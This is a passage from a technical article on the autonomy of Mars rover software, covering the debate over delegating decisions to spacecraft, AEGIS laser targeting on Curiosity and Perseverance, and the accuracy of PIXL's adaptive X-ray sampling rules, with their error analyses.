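| E1 | People control it mainly in real time, with limited onboard capability for safety | None, because of the delay; holding a core until people approve the sealing is the nearest |
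| E2 | It carries out a plan that people made and stored on board | Moving the arm |
| E3 | It adapts by responding to events | Measuring a point for longer after detecting a listed mineral |
| E4 | It receives goals and replans to achieve them | Finding a path to a waypoint, though only for driving |

Ocón and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no space mission had used E4. Their statement apparently excludes limited experiments such as Remote Agent, software that planned and carried out activities on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Perseverance's On Board Planner, which came into use later, is also hard to classify, because it schedules activities but does not create the list of them.

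Assigning one level to the whole rover would hide these differences. Perseverance does most of its own steering, but people on Earth use detailed models to check the arm's movements for collisions before the rover makes them. The level also doesn't indicate how serious an error would be. Software that lengthened a measurement when it detected a mineral and software that sealed a tube when it detected the same mineral would both be at E3, but an error might waste half a minute in the first case and a tube in the second.

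The four levels also don't specify who makes the final decision. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) uses a scale that does. At its third level, the system proposes a course of action for the mission and people approve it. At the fourth, the system acts and then reports. A rover at E4 could work either way.

The detailed requirements of the ECSS standard already support a finer division. People on the ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually and read the parameters it uses. In normal operation, a function they switched off must stay off until they switch it on again. A designer can therefore leave laser targeting on and keep core selection off.

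European engineers have built rover software that works at all four levels. *The ERGO framework and its use in planetary/orbital scenarios* (Ocón, Colmenero and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software may request a sharper picture of an interesting rock it finds in a wide-angle one. The planner adds the request only if it is compatible with all the pending goals. The rover has considerable freedom to rearrange its plan, but in this case it can only photograph the rock.

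More freedom also makes the rover harder to predict. GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems* explains that when people send a high-level command, they don't know exactly which low-level commands will follow. That is acceptable when the software is taking a few extra photographs, but before letting it control a drill, engineers would have to show that every sequence it might produce was safe.

### The argument over wider delegation

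In *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), Masahiro Ono of JPL, who also led the ARIEL work, argues with Selva and colleagues that spacecraft should have much more authority. They point out that NASA explored Mars with 22 missions over several decades, each building on what earlier ones had found. A journey to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so the same approach there would take centuries. The team instead wants a single spacecraft to explore an unknown world, form hypotheses about it and test them on the spot. They argue that this requires moving decisions from people on Earth to software on board, because distance limits how quickly and how much a spacecraft can communicate with Earth. *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology* (2025) also describes future spacecraft that would select high-priority samples in real time.

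Wang and colleagues favour narrower limits. They would base the machine's authority on the time available for each task, so that people could still supervise anything that changes slowly. They want designers to specify in advance which actions an autonomous system may take, what evidence would confirm that an action worked, and when the system must stop or ask for help. They also warn against relying on the software's confidence in its own classification. An odd reading might come from an unusual rock, a badly prepared sample or a poorly configured instrument, and each calls for a different response. If the response uses up scarce material, a wrong guess about the cause may destroy the evidence. Even for missions to ocean worlds, where the case for autonomy is strong, *Water/Hycean Worlds & Oceanography* (2024) predicts that machine learning will add to the work of teams on Earth rather than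 replace it.

Supporters of wider delegation object to the advice to stop and ask because help may be hardest to get when the spacecraft most needs it. Ono and colleagues note that communication can slow down badly when something goes wrong, as it did on the Galileo and Deep Space 1 missions. They also accept the strict condition that nobody should require an AI system to assert anything it can't independently verify.

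Their own examples show how far off this is. Rovers handle routine driving well, but when Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, people needed 39 sols to free it. The authors say that onboard software still can't recover from such trouble, and that people still do most of the planning for arm work and sampling, partly because failures there have serious consequences. Supporters of narrow delegation could use the same facts to argue that people should keep making those decisions for now.

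Wang and colleagues agree that a machine should act locally when an opportunity will pass before people can respond. Much of the disagreement is therefore about W. A Europa lander that can operate for only 20 days loses a great deal by waiting. A rock in Jezero Crater has been there for billions of years, and leaving it until tomorrow usually loses one sol of a long mission. The argument for wide delegation is therefore strong for the outer solar system and weak for choosing cores on Mars.

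The harder problem for the outer solar system is estimating p. A threshold of 50% is little help if nobody can tell whether the software reaches it. Ono and colleagues concede that a spacecraft bound for a world such as Neptune's moon Triton would have to learn about its surroundings after it arrived, because suitable training images don't exist.

A rover on Mars could test its judgment by recording which rock it would have drilled, then waiting for the team's decision as usual. Comparing the two choices would take some computing time but use no sample tubes. Proud and colleagues similarly proposed running test projects for functions that people didn't yet trust, until the trust limit rose.

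## Letting the rover choose rocks from camera images

Choosing targets after a drive is the rock-selection task that Mars missions have delegated to software the longest. The targeting software AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) started in 2010 by choosing rocks for the rover Opportunity to photograph. It began choosing laser targets on Curiosity in 2016 and on Perseverance in 2022. By May 11, 2026, JPL had counted 596 AEGIS targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance, enough to show where this kind of software does well and where it goes wrong.

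### From a picture to a laser shot

On July 14, 2016, Curiosity finished a 13-metre drive and photographed the ground with its navigation camera. Less than 30 minutes later, its laser instrument, ChemCam, fired at a rock that nobody on Earth had seen. According to JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*, scientists had set the target-selection software to look for bright outcrop because the darker rocks in that area tended to be loose.

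AEGIS starts from a stereo picture, which a program named Rockster searches for closed outlines. Rockster has no model of what a rock is, and relies on the fact that a sharp change in brightness often marks the edge of an object. Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, describe how it works:

1. Rockster smooths the picture, which leaves fewer edges to process, and measures how steeply the brightness changes at each point.
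2. It links the steepest points into lines. Many of these lines are useless, because the horizon produces a long one and the texture inside a rock produces many short ones.
3. It cuts the lines where they bend sharply, then joins pieces whose ends lie close together. Joining matters for outcrop, because a little soil lying across the rock breaks up its edge.
4. It floods the picture. Tech Briefs compares this to pouring in water from the sides and letting no water cross a line. Each area that stays dry becomes a candidate target.

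AEGIS measures properties of each candidate such as its average brightness, size, elongation, distance and how rugged its edge is. Brightness can be a clue to what a rock is made of, but it also depends on shadows and the angle of the Sun. The software then discards unsuitable candidates, such as those beyond the laser's seven-metre range or too small for a row of laser points. It ranks the rest, locates the best one or two, and points the laser at them.

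The whole process takes 150 to 450 seconds, depending mostly on how many candidates Rockster finds. Curiosity's processor runs at 133 megahertz, and AEGIS can use only 16 megabytes of memory. Estlin and colleagues also described TextureCam, a program that learns to recognise surfaces from pictures people have labelled, but they planned to include it only if there was room. In 2024 Perseverance was still using Rockster.

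AEGIS has a second mode, in which people choose the rock and the software only corrects the aim. The rover's pointing is uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or 1 centimetre at 5 metres, and many of the mineral veins that interest scientists are less than half a centimetre wide. AEGIS takes a close-up picture, finds the vein and adjusts the aim. This adds 90 to 100 seconds, according to *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*, by Francis, Estlin and colleagues.

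### What the scientists set

Scientists control the ranking through a target profile, a group of settings that describes the kind of rock they prefer. For each property, they choose whether high or low values are better and how much the property counts. AEGIS then gives each candidate the score

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ.

Each x is a measured property. Its α is +1 if the scientists prefer high values and −1 if they prefer low ones, and its β is a weight between 0 and 1.

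In the invented scene below, brightness and size run from 0 to 1. Both profiles weight brightness at 1 and size at 0.5, and both discard anything smaller than 0.3.

| Candidate | Brightness | Size | Score for "bright and large" | Score for "dark and large" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale slab of outcrop | 0.8 | 0.5 | **1.05** | −0.55 |
| Dark boulder | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | **0.15** |
| Patch of pale soil | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
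| Bright pebble | 1.0 | 0.2 | Discarded | Discarded |

The rover measures the slab under one profile and the boulder under the other. Without the size limit, the pebble would have scored 1.10 and beaten the slab. The formula doesn't test whether a candidate is rock. If the slab were missing, software correctly following the "bright and large" profile would aim the laser at the soil.

People also decide where the camera points, how many targets the rover may measure and how the laser fires. AEGIS can't change these settings or drive the rover closer to a promising rock.

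The scientists can write a new profile for every run, but Perseverance's team seldom needs to. Francis and colleagues report in their 2024 paper on that rover that one profile can work for long periods across varied ground. For most runs, the team only has to choose where to point the camera and check a few key settings.

### Sixteen runs on Opportunity

On Opportunity, AEGIS only chose what a camera would photograph, so a poor choice did little harm. The developers had tuned the software on 246 pictures of terrain ranging from dunes to bedrock, taken by Opportunity and its twin, Spirit. The complete system first ran on Mars in March 2010. For each run, the rover sent to Earth the positions of up to ten top-ranked candidates and a detailed colour picture of the top choice, so people could see what the software had picked.

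Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues list the first sixteen runs in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*. Their results add up to 117 reported candidates, of which 97 (83%) were rock. That share varied widely between types of ground.

| What the picture showed | Runs | Candidates that were rock | Candidates that were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of rock | 10 | 96 | 1 |
| Mainly soil | 5 | 1 | 19 |
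| Not analysed in time | 1 | – | – |

AEGIS made about one error in a hundred on rocky ground. On soil, it correctly reported nothing in two runs and made nearly all of its mistakes in the other three. Testing it only on rocky ground would have underestimated its overall error rate.

The three bad runs had different causes. In one, a drive stopped early in the middle of a turn, which unexpectedly left the rover's wheel tracks in view, and Rockster outlined the ridges of pressed soil. In another, the top pick was a set of cables on the rover's deck. The software used a map of the deck to ignore that part of the image, but the cables stuck out slightly beyond the mapped area. In the third, the settings allowed candidates smaller than 25 pixels, and the software picked specks near the horizon. The team changed the settings after the cable and horizon errors. It was less concerned about the tracks,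 because wheels sometimes turn up material that scientists want to see.

In the remaining run, AEGIS reached its time limit and stopped without choosing anything. This wasted the time the team had set aside but didn't affect the rest of the rover's schedule.

### Adding a laser

Photographing a cable does no harm. Firing a laser at one might, so the versions for Curiosity and Perseverance needed stricter checks.

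The mission gave AEGIS control of Curiosity's laser in stages. After installing the software in October 2015, the team had it process pictures and select targets, then gradually let it act on its selections, and finally let it point the instrument and fire. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, say these trials took until February 2016, partly because the team wanted to assess each round before starting the next. Routine use began that May.

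Perseverance's team followed a similar order. From March 2022, the rover took close-up pictures of rocks AEGIS had selected but did not fire its laser at them, and the team adjusted several settings between tests. The laser first fired at AEGIS targets on sol 442, in May, according to NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap*. Matthew Brand, an engineer on the laser team, writes that an upgrade in February 2023 let AEGIS choose up to five rocks at a time, look in front of the rover as well as to its right, and add infrared measurements that help identify minerals.

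The two main dangers are that sunlight entering SuperCam's telescope could damage the instrument and that its laser could damage the rover. The laser is strong enough to leave small pits in the titanium plate the team uses for calibration. Perseverance's main flight software therefore rejects any command that would point SuperCam unsafely close to the Sun or fire the laser at the rover.

A refusal protects the hardware but loses the measurement. AEGIS avoids this by excluding rocks in unsafe directions while it is still choosing a target. It identifies those directions by calculating where the Sun is and how the arm and suspension are positioned. The main flight software still checks every command afterwards. According to JPL, AEGIS has never triggered that protection on Perseverance.

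A safe choice can become unsafe if the rover waits before firing its laser. Perseverance can select a rock, sleep, and measure the rock when it wakes. If the arm moved in the meantime, it might now be in the laser's path, and if the rover drove, the stored direction would be wrong. Just before the measurement, the software checks whether the arm or the wheels have moved since the selection, and cancels the target if they have. People try not to schedule such movements between selection and measurement, because a cancelled target means a lost observation.

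### What the 93% figure measures

The success rates in the earlier laser example, more than 93% with AEGIS and about 24% without it, come from the software's first year on Curiosity. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*, evaluated its choices over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving, through ground the rover had not visited before. Every observation produced a successful chemical measurement.

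A choice counted as correct only if it matched the scientists' request. When they asked for bedrock, an ordinary piece of bedrock was correct, but a meteorite lying next to it would not have been, however much they would have liked to study it.

The 24% success rate expected without AEGIS matters as much as the 93% with it. Before AEGIS, Curiosity sometimes fired its laser "blind" at a fixed angle after a drive and measured whatever was there. Raymond Francis, who led the engineering work for AEGIS on Curiosity, says in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017) that half of those shots hit soil. Others would have hit the wrong kind of rock, so 24% is plausible. On a plain of unbroken bedrock, blind shots would do nearly as well as AEGIS, and a score of 93% would be unimpressive.

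The first year was a small test. *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* reports 54 uses of the software between May 13, 2016 and April 7, 2017, two of which only corrected the aim. If each of the other 52 had produced one choice, a success rate above 93% would have allowed at most three misses. Two more misses would have lowered the rate to about 90%.

JPL also reports results for Curiosity's first four years with AEGIS, which are a better guide to long-term performance. The software hit the preferred material more than 86% of the time, compared with less than 20% for blind shots. It hit rock of any kind more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 40% for blind shots. The preferred material may have been harder to find in those years, since the expected rate for blind shots also fell. If the software's true rates are close to 86% and 90%, most of its misses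 hit soil rather than the wrong kind of rock.

AEGIS has also led to discoveries that no target profile specified. On sol 1612 it chose a Curiosity target with more chlorine than ChemCam had ever measured. On Perseverance, a target it chose on sol 910 gave the first detection in Jezero Crater of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system. AEGIS couldn't have chosen either target for its composition, because navigation images don't show chlorine or silica content. It helped by getting more rocks measured. Curiosity's average rose about 22% after AEGIS came into use, from 255 laser shots per sol to 311, and some of the extra shots happened to hit something unusual.

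### Half the targets on a long drive

JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Can Choose Laser Targets on Its Own* (2016) noted that scientists still chose most of Curiosity's laser targets when AEGIS began routine work on the rover. Perseverance has sometimes relied on AEGIS much more. Between sols 1092 and 1175, in 2024, the rover drove 2.44 kilometres from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel. The team wrote 48 plans for the journey and included AEGIS in 45. People and AEGIS each chose 56 of the 112 targets that SuperCam measured with its laser and infrared instruments. In 35 of the plans AEGIS chose at least half of the targets, and in 12 it chose all of them.

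Long drives left less time for targets chosen by people, while AEGIS could still work after each one, so the even split doesn't mean that the scientists trusted the software as much as themselves. But they kept including it, and Francis and colleagues say that the scientists usually leave it out only when energy is very short or another activity needs the time, which suggests that they find the results worth having.

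AEGIS also chose targets unusually often on this journey. About a third of the 170 targets it had chosen on Perseverance by late September 2024 came from these 83 sols, roughly a tenth of the time it had been in use. It chose another 123 over the next 19 months or so, bringing the total to 293 by May 2026. It averaged about six targets a month both before and after September 2024.

### Mistakes on Perseverance

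Perseverance's usual profile favours light-toned outcrop because bedrock in Jezero Crater is usually paler than the soil around it. Where there is little or no outcrop, AEGIS commonly picks a loose rock instead. It mistakenly picks pale soil mostly when the loose rocks are also few, small, dark or in shadow, as expected from the scoring formula.

Rough soil seems to make this worse. Francis and colleagues suggest that a rough surface gives Rockster more edges, including more that it can join into closed outlines. Rockster then identifies a patch of lumpy ground as a rock.

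SuperCam photographs each target before and after firing, so the team can see when the laser has hit soil. The team could change the profile in response, but it has mostly accepted these mistakes. They are a small minority of the choices, and the scientists sometimes measure soil on purpose. Rockster already runs in a mode that accepts fewer false outlines but misses some real rocks, and tightening the filters further would leave more runs with no target.

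A few runs have ended without a measurement. In one, the rover had steered itself to the end of a drive and stopped on a slope with its camera facing west and tilted upward, so the Sun was in the picture. Rockster found very few outlines in the glare, and AEGIS discarded all of them because the stereo distances were unreliable. The rover was right not to make a SuperCam measurement from such a poor image.

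The team traced the problem to the camera's direction. For the rest of that series of drives, it chose directions that would usually face away from the west. It couldn't guarantee this, because a rover that finds its own path may not stop at the expected angle. Anyone who combines self-driving with automatic targeting should expect such problems, and test the targeting on pictures from awkward stopping positions as well as good ones.

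### What a wrong choice costs

A wrong laser target wastes only a few minutes, which the break-even rule easily allows. It can do more harm indirectly, because people use the results to make larger decisions. Data from AEGIS targets sometimes reach Earth in time to affect the next sol's plan. Francis and Estlin give the example of a site with three types of rock. If AEGIS has already measured one, the scientists can concentrate on the other two. This saves time, but it could mislead them if the measured rock is not typical of its type.

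On Perseverance, the results have also influenced whether the team stays at a site. JPL describes a case in which they showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the scientists were looking for, so the team drove on without spending time on a sample. But software that favours pale outcrop provides much less evidence about the dark rocks beside it. Before the team leaves a site based on a few automatic measurements, it needs to check which types of rock they covered.

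### What a preference for pale outcrop can miss

Dark rocks and loose rocks are the most obvious omissions from the usual profile. That profile could easily rank a loose rock like Rochette, which the mission chose for its first cores, below a paler piece of bedrock nearby.

Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers*, tested how often AEGIS would choose something new. They used pictures from 28 sols on which Curiosity had seen at least one unfamiliar feature, such as a bright vein or a rock that had eroded into plates. Francis reviewed the outlines that Rockster found and marked those that the science team might have considered new. The researchers counted how many of these each method placed in its top two choices, out of a possible 54.

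| Method | New targets in the top two |
|---|---|
| Random choice, average of ten trials | 14.5 |
| AEGIS with the scientists' profiles | 23 |
| Best novelty method | 34 |

The best novelty method, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the collection of candidates at random values of their brightness and shape. An unusual candidate is isolated after a few splits, so the method ranks it highly. AEGIS did better than chance, perhaps because some new features were also bright or large, but it missed more than half of what it could have found. Its developers did not design it for this task, but the result shows that a profile describing only what scientists already expect to see can miss much of what is new.

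A better ranking can't help if Rockster never outlines the rock. In 2014 Curiosity came across two large, dark meteorites, later named Lebanon and Littleton. *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images* (Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2021) reports that Rockster outlined neither of them in the grey navigation picture, where even a person would have trouble seeing them. In a colour picture taken three sols later they stood out, and the novelty methods all chose them. The researchers say they need more tests to separate the effect of colour on finding rocks from its effect on ranking them.

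A mission could reduce these gaps. If the rover has time for two targets after a drive, it could choose one by the profile and the other by a novelty score, or occasionally run a profile for dark, loose rocks. Some of those extra shots would hit odd shadows or dull pebbles, but each would take only a few minutes. A person would still have to search the original pictures to find the rocks that Rockster never outlines.

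## Letting the rover act on a rock's chemistry

AEGIS chooses rocks by their appearance, while the adaptive sampling software for PIXL, the X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, uses a rock's chemical elements to look for particular minerals. As far as its developers know, it was the first software to make real-time decisions on another planet based on a chemical analysis (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*).

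The software decides only which points in a scan get an extra 30 seconds, but it does so thousands of times a night. The team later compared the software's choices with a fuller analysis on Earth and found how often each kind of error occurred and, in most cases, why.

### From an X-ray spectrum to a decision

A typical PIXL scan covers 5 by 7 millimetres and has 2,337 points. The arm puts the instrument in place before sunset, and the scan runs overnight for about 10 hours. Measuring every point for an extra 30 seconds would add more than 19 hours. The team can't pick the best points in advance, because many of the mineral grains it wants to study are no wider than the X-ray beam, which is about 0.12 millimetres across.

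At each point, PIXL goes through the same steps:

1. It fires X-rays at the rock for 10 seconds. Atoms in the rock absorb some of this energy and give off X-rays of their own, at energies that differ from element to element. Two detectors, one on each side of the beam, record them.
2. The software adds the two detectors' counts together to make one spectrum, which has 4,096 narrow energy channels.
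3. It reduces the spectrum to 22 numbers. Nearly all of them measure the signal in a band of energies where one element, such as iron or phosphorus, has a peak. For most bands, the software first subtracts an estimate of the background.
4. It compares the 22 numbers with a set of rules that the team has sent from Earth. If a rule fires, PIXL measures the same point for another 30 seconds, which the team calls a long dwell.
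5. PIXL's six small legs move it to the next point.

A point with a long dwell gets 40 seconds in total instead of 10. Random noise in an X-ray count grows only with the square root of the measuring time, so the longer measurement doubles the signal-to-noise ratio (√(40/10) = 2).

The team also limits the number of long dwells, usually to 45 per scan, or 22.5 minutes in total. This keeps the scan within its scheduled time however many interesting points PIXL finds. Once PIXL reaches the limit, it measures every remaining point for only 10 seconds.

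### The comparison in symbols

Most of the rules check whether the 22 numbers form a particular pattern. If ψ stands for the list of 22 numbers and w for a list of 22 weights, the rule fires when

(w · ψ) / (|w| |ψ|) > β.

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which the software calculates by multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths keeps the score between −1 and 1, and a score of 1 means that the measurements have exactly the same proportions as the weights. The threshold, β, is zero for the rules that the team derived by machine learning, so those rules fire whenever the score is positive.

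The example below uses three of the real weights from the phosphate rule, rounded, with invented measurements.

| Band | Weight | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 0.956 | 2 | 1 |
| Magnesium | −0.158 | 3 | 3 |
| Silicon | −0.098 | 10 | 10 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.46 | −0.50 |
| Score | | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Result | | Long dwell | Next point |

Doubling all three measurements at Point A would leave its score at 0.04, because the rule depends only on the proportions between the bands, not on the overall strength of the signal. This is one reason a rule can trigger at a point with less of a compound than the scientists asked for.

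A reviewer can partly check a rule by reading its weights. In the chromium, manganese and phosphate rules, the largest weight belongs to the expected element. One of titanium's peaks overlaps the band for cerium, so it makes sense that the titanium rule gives that band its largest weight, though this can look like a mistake. The carbonate rule has no dominant positive weight, and its developers call it "somewhat inscrutable". A reviewer has to rely on tests for a rule like that.

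The copper and zirconium rules instead fire when the signal in one band changes by much more than its usual random variation, with thresholds of six standard deviations for copper and seven for zirconium.

### Learning the weights from earlier scans

The weights come from points PIXL had already measured on Mars, between sols 125 and 751. For each compound, the team chose a minimum concentration and labelled each point +1 if above the minimum and −1 if below. For most compounds, the labels came from PIQUANT, a program on Earth that estimates how much of each oxide a point contains. PIXL can't run this kind of analysis on board. A standard machine-learning program then searched for the weights that best reproduced the labels across tens of thousands of points.

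Lowering the minimum generally makes the rule catch more of the points it should, but even a small change can greatly alter the number of false positives. For chromium, the team trained 27 candidate rules, each with a different minimum, and ran them all on the old scans. It then used its judgment to pick one that gave many correct long dwells and few wrong ones. That rule used a minimum of 2.25% chromium oxide by weight. The phosphate rule used 3.5% phosphorus oxide.

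The team ran these trials in a simulator built from PIXL's flight software. It checked the simulator by replaying earlier scans with the rules the rover had at the time, and got the same 22 numbers and the same long dwells as on Mars. But the team used the same data to develop and choose the new rules, which tends to make rules look better than they are, so the scans that followed were a fairer test.

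Early in the mission, PIXL had collected too little data for this method, so the team used triangular diagrams, which geologists use to show the proportions of three groups of compounds. The team drew a line that separated the mineral they wanted from the other two groups, and used approximate formulas to turn the line into weights for the 22 bands. This also works for a mineral the rover has never measured, as long as the team can say where it would fall on such a diagram. Once the rover had collected enough data, the team rederived all of these rules with machine learning.

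### Twelve scans in 2023

The new rules first ran on sol 847, in July 2023. Lawson and colleagues assess them up to sol 921, in September 2023. The first three columns of numbers below come from their assessment, and precision and recall are calculated from them.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 126 | 19 | 2 | 87% | 98% |
| Phosphate | 54 | 22 | 4 | 71% | 93% |
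| Titanium | 25 | 31 | 4 | 45% | 86% |
| Carbonate | 68 | 85 | 488 | 44% | 12% |
| Manganese | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

The chromium and titanium rules are meant to detect spinels, metal oxide minerals that usually make up only a small part of a rock. These two rules and the phosphate rule detected most of what they were meant to, but more than half of the titanium rule's long dwells were wrong. The manganese rule fired too rarely to judge.

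A point counts as "right" here if the analysis on Earth found more of the compound than the scientists' minimum. Some "wrong" points were only slightly below that minimum, so a long dwell there might still have been useful.

The "missed" counts also leave out every point that PIXL reached after using up its budget, which it did in ten of the twelve scans. The table covers about 13,300 points, roughly half of those PIXL measured. A mineral in the other half doesn't count as missed even if PIXL spent only 10 seconds on it.

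The table also seems to omit the last two scans. A separate list in the paper has 215 long dwells for the chromium rule, including 72 on sols 920 and 921. Without those 72, the total is 143, close to the 145 in the table.

### Why a false positive rate of 0.16% is not small

The phosphate rule triggered 76 long dwells, of which 22 (29%) were wrong. Its false positive rate is 0.16%, which is those 22 errors divided by the 13,352 points that did not have enough phosphate. A table caption in the 2024 preprint instead defines the false positive rate as wrong triggers divided by all triggers, which would give 29%. The values printed in the table fit the usual definition, so the error is in the caption's formula.

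The two figures differ so much because phosphate is rare. Only 58 of the points in the table, about 0.43%, had enough of it to count. If r is the share of points that have the mineral, t is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = tr / (tr + f(1 − r)).

The table below keeps the phosphate rule's recall and false positive rate and changes only how common the mineral is.

| Share of points with phosphate | Right triggers per 10,000 points | Wrong triggers per 10,000 points | Share of triggers that are wrong |
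|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 931 | 15 | 2% |
| 0.43% (as on Mars) | 40 | 16 | 29% |
| 0.043% | 4 | 16 | 80% |

The number of wrong triggers hardly changes, because nearly all the points lack phosphate in every case, but the number of right ones falls as the rock contains less phosphate. A team that tested this rule on a phosphate-rich rock would therefore find it almost always right, and might not expect the larger share of wrong triggers on an ordinary rock. Before using a rule to look for something rare, a mission needs to estimate how rare it is and use that estimate to calculate the rule's precision.

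A rate of 29% is acceptable for PIXL because the 22 wrong phosphate triggers took only 11 minutes in total, spread over several nights. The same rate would be far too high for a rule that sealed sample tubes.

### Calcium that looked like phosphorus

At a few points, the phosphate rule fired although the rock contained very little phosphorus, because some X-rays from calcium were counted as phosphorus. A calcium X-ray has an energy of 3.69 kiloelectronvolts (keV). When it hits one of PIXL's silicon detectors, it sometimes makes a silicon atom emit another X-ray, which escapes with 1.74 keV. The detector then registers only the remaining 1.95 keV, which falls inside the phosphorus band, centred on 2.01 keV.

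Only a small share of calcium's X-rays lose energy in this way, but in a calcium-rich grain they can be enough to trigger the rule. Penalising calcium in the rule isn't an easy fix, because the main phosphate minerals on Mars also contain calcium. A full analysis on Earth can account for the energy loss by modelling the whole spectrum.

### Crystals that looked like copper

The copper rule did worst, with a precision of 19%. Lawson and colleagues list 21 copper triggers in five scans, and only four of them, all on sol 851, came from rock that was actually rich in copper.

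Most of the false triggers came from diffraction. Atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers, which reflect X-rays of certain energies in certain directions. If a reflected beam hits one of PIXL's detectors at the energy of copper's peak, it looks like copper. The rule's threshold of six standard deviations didn't prevent these triggers, because it filters out random noise and a diffraction peak is a strong, real signal.

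People found the errors by comparing the signals from the two detectors. An element gives off X-rays in all directions, so its peak should appear in both signals, but a reflected beam may reach only one detector. At most of the false copper points, the "copper" peak was much higher in one signal than in the other. The software on Mars couldn't make this comparison because it had already added the two signals together.

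Scientists on Earth routinely use the difference between the detectors when they study PIXL's data. Jones, Flannery and colleagues (2025), in *In situ crystallographic mapping constrains sulfate precipitation and timing in Jezero crater*, subtracted one detector's counts from the other's to find diffraction peaks, guided by a machine-learning program. They used the peaks to map how crystals were oriented in veins of calcium sulfate, and concluded that one vein had formed more than 80 metres underground. *In situ evidence for serpentinization within the Máaz formation, Jezero crater, Mars* (2025) used the unaffected detector alone to estimate the amount of an element when diffraction overlapped that element's peak.

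A similar check on board would probably have stopped most of the false copper triggers. It would need to allow some difference between the two detectors' counts, because a rough or tilted surface also makes them differ, and PIXL scans natural surfaces as well as abraded ones.

Lawson and colleagues write that diffraction has had no noticeable effect on the software's performance. This is fair for the software as a whole, since the 17 false copper triggers were about 3% of the 511 long dwells in the twelve scans. But diffraction did noticeably affect the copper rule, setting it off more often than copper did.

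### Carbonates without carbon

The carbonate rule missed 488 of 556 points. PIXL can't detect the X-rays from carbon, so even people have to infer carbonate from the other elements. They analyse the signals from the two detectors separately, try to remove the effects of diffraction, and may use a different formula for each scan. The software has to approximate their result using one fixed set of weights and the detectors' combined signal. The training data also mixed several types of carbonate, on both ground-down and natural surfaces.

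For these reasons, the rule's developers find it remarkable that it works at all. They say it appears to perform well when they look at the maps, because its long dwells fall in the part of the diagram where carbonates belong. But more than half of those dwells were at points below the minimum, so it would be a poor rule for decisions where mistakes matter more.

Missing so many carbonate points did little harm, and finding them all might have been worse. In the second scan of a rock named Gabletop Mountain, on sol 880, scientists identified carbonate at 1,232 of the 2,581 points. If the carbonate points were spread evenly, a rule that caught every one would have used all 45 long dwells within about the first 95 points of the scan. PIXL would then have had no long dwells left for the rarer minerals in the rest of the scan.

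### When the budget runs out

The software assigns long dwells to suitable points in the order it reaches them. On sol 865, at a rock named Dragon's Egg, it used the last of its 45 long dwells at point 1,254, not quite halfway through the scan. Three zirconium-rich points came later, the first only 23 points further on, and none received a long dwell. When the team replayed the scan in the simulator, the zirconium rule fired correctly at all three.

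This was especially disappointing because the 2023 update was mainly meant to fix the zirconium rule. Noise had been triggering the earlier version, and the software had made the noise worse by subtracting an unreliable estimate of the background. Zirconium minerals are also the smallest the team looks for, usually less than a hundredth of a millimetre across, so a scan rarely hits one.

Better accuracy alone would not have solved the problem. Most of the long dwells on sol 865 met the phosphate rule, most of the rest met the chromium rule, and none met the carbonate rule. The software ran out of long dwells mainly because it kept finding minerals it was supposed to find. Reserving three long dwells for zirconium would have been enough, and would have meant three fewer for minerals that PIXL had already measured many times. Capping the number of long dwells under each rule would have a similar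 effect.

A larger budget is another option, but it is hard to know how large it should be. On sol 567, under the earlier rules, the team allowed 150 long dwells on a rock named Novarupta, and PIXL used only one.

In other scans, carbonates took up much of the budget. The carbonate rule fired at about a third of the long dwells in the twelve scans, including 40 of the 60 on sol 887. Lawson and colleagues suggest that future rules could reduce or drop these long dwells in carbonate-rich rocks. The rules they describe date from March 2023. NASA JPL reported in July 2024 that the list of minerals that can trigger a long dwell was growing, and NASA's *Mars Perseverance Sol 1655* shows that PIXL was still in use in October 2025.

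### Working out which rule fired

PIXL records that it made a long dwell but not which rule triggered it. To get the counts above, the team back on Earth had to rerun the software on all the data, one rule at a time, and then remove the points where PIXL could not have made a long dwell on Mars.

The reconstruction worked because the team had the full spectrum from every point and a simulator that behaved exactly like the software on the rover. A mission that sent home only the highlights of each scan could not have done it. Some long dwells still have more than one possible cause. On sol 865, the phosphate, chromium and titanium rules fired a total of 53 times, but PIXL made only 45 long dwells. Several points must therefore have satisfied two or more rules. Recording a rule number with each long dwell would have taken very little data.

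### What the extra time gained

To measure the benefit, the scientists added together the spectra from all the points in a scan where they had identified the same mineral, once with the 10-second measurements alone and once with the long dwells included. Some of the results are below.

| Scan | Mineral | Short measurements only | With long dwells | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Helene, sol 847 | Spinels | 80 s | 290 s | False zinc and yttrium removed |
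| Lake Haiyaha, sol 851 | Copper-rich points | 40 s | 160 s | False zirconium removed |
| Dragon's Egg, sol 865 | Phosphates | 600 s | 1,260 s | False zirconium removed; phosphorus oxide revised from 10.4% to 7.9% |
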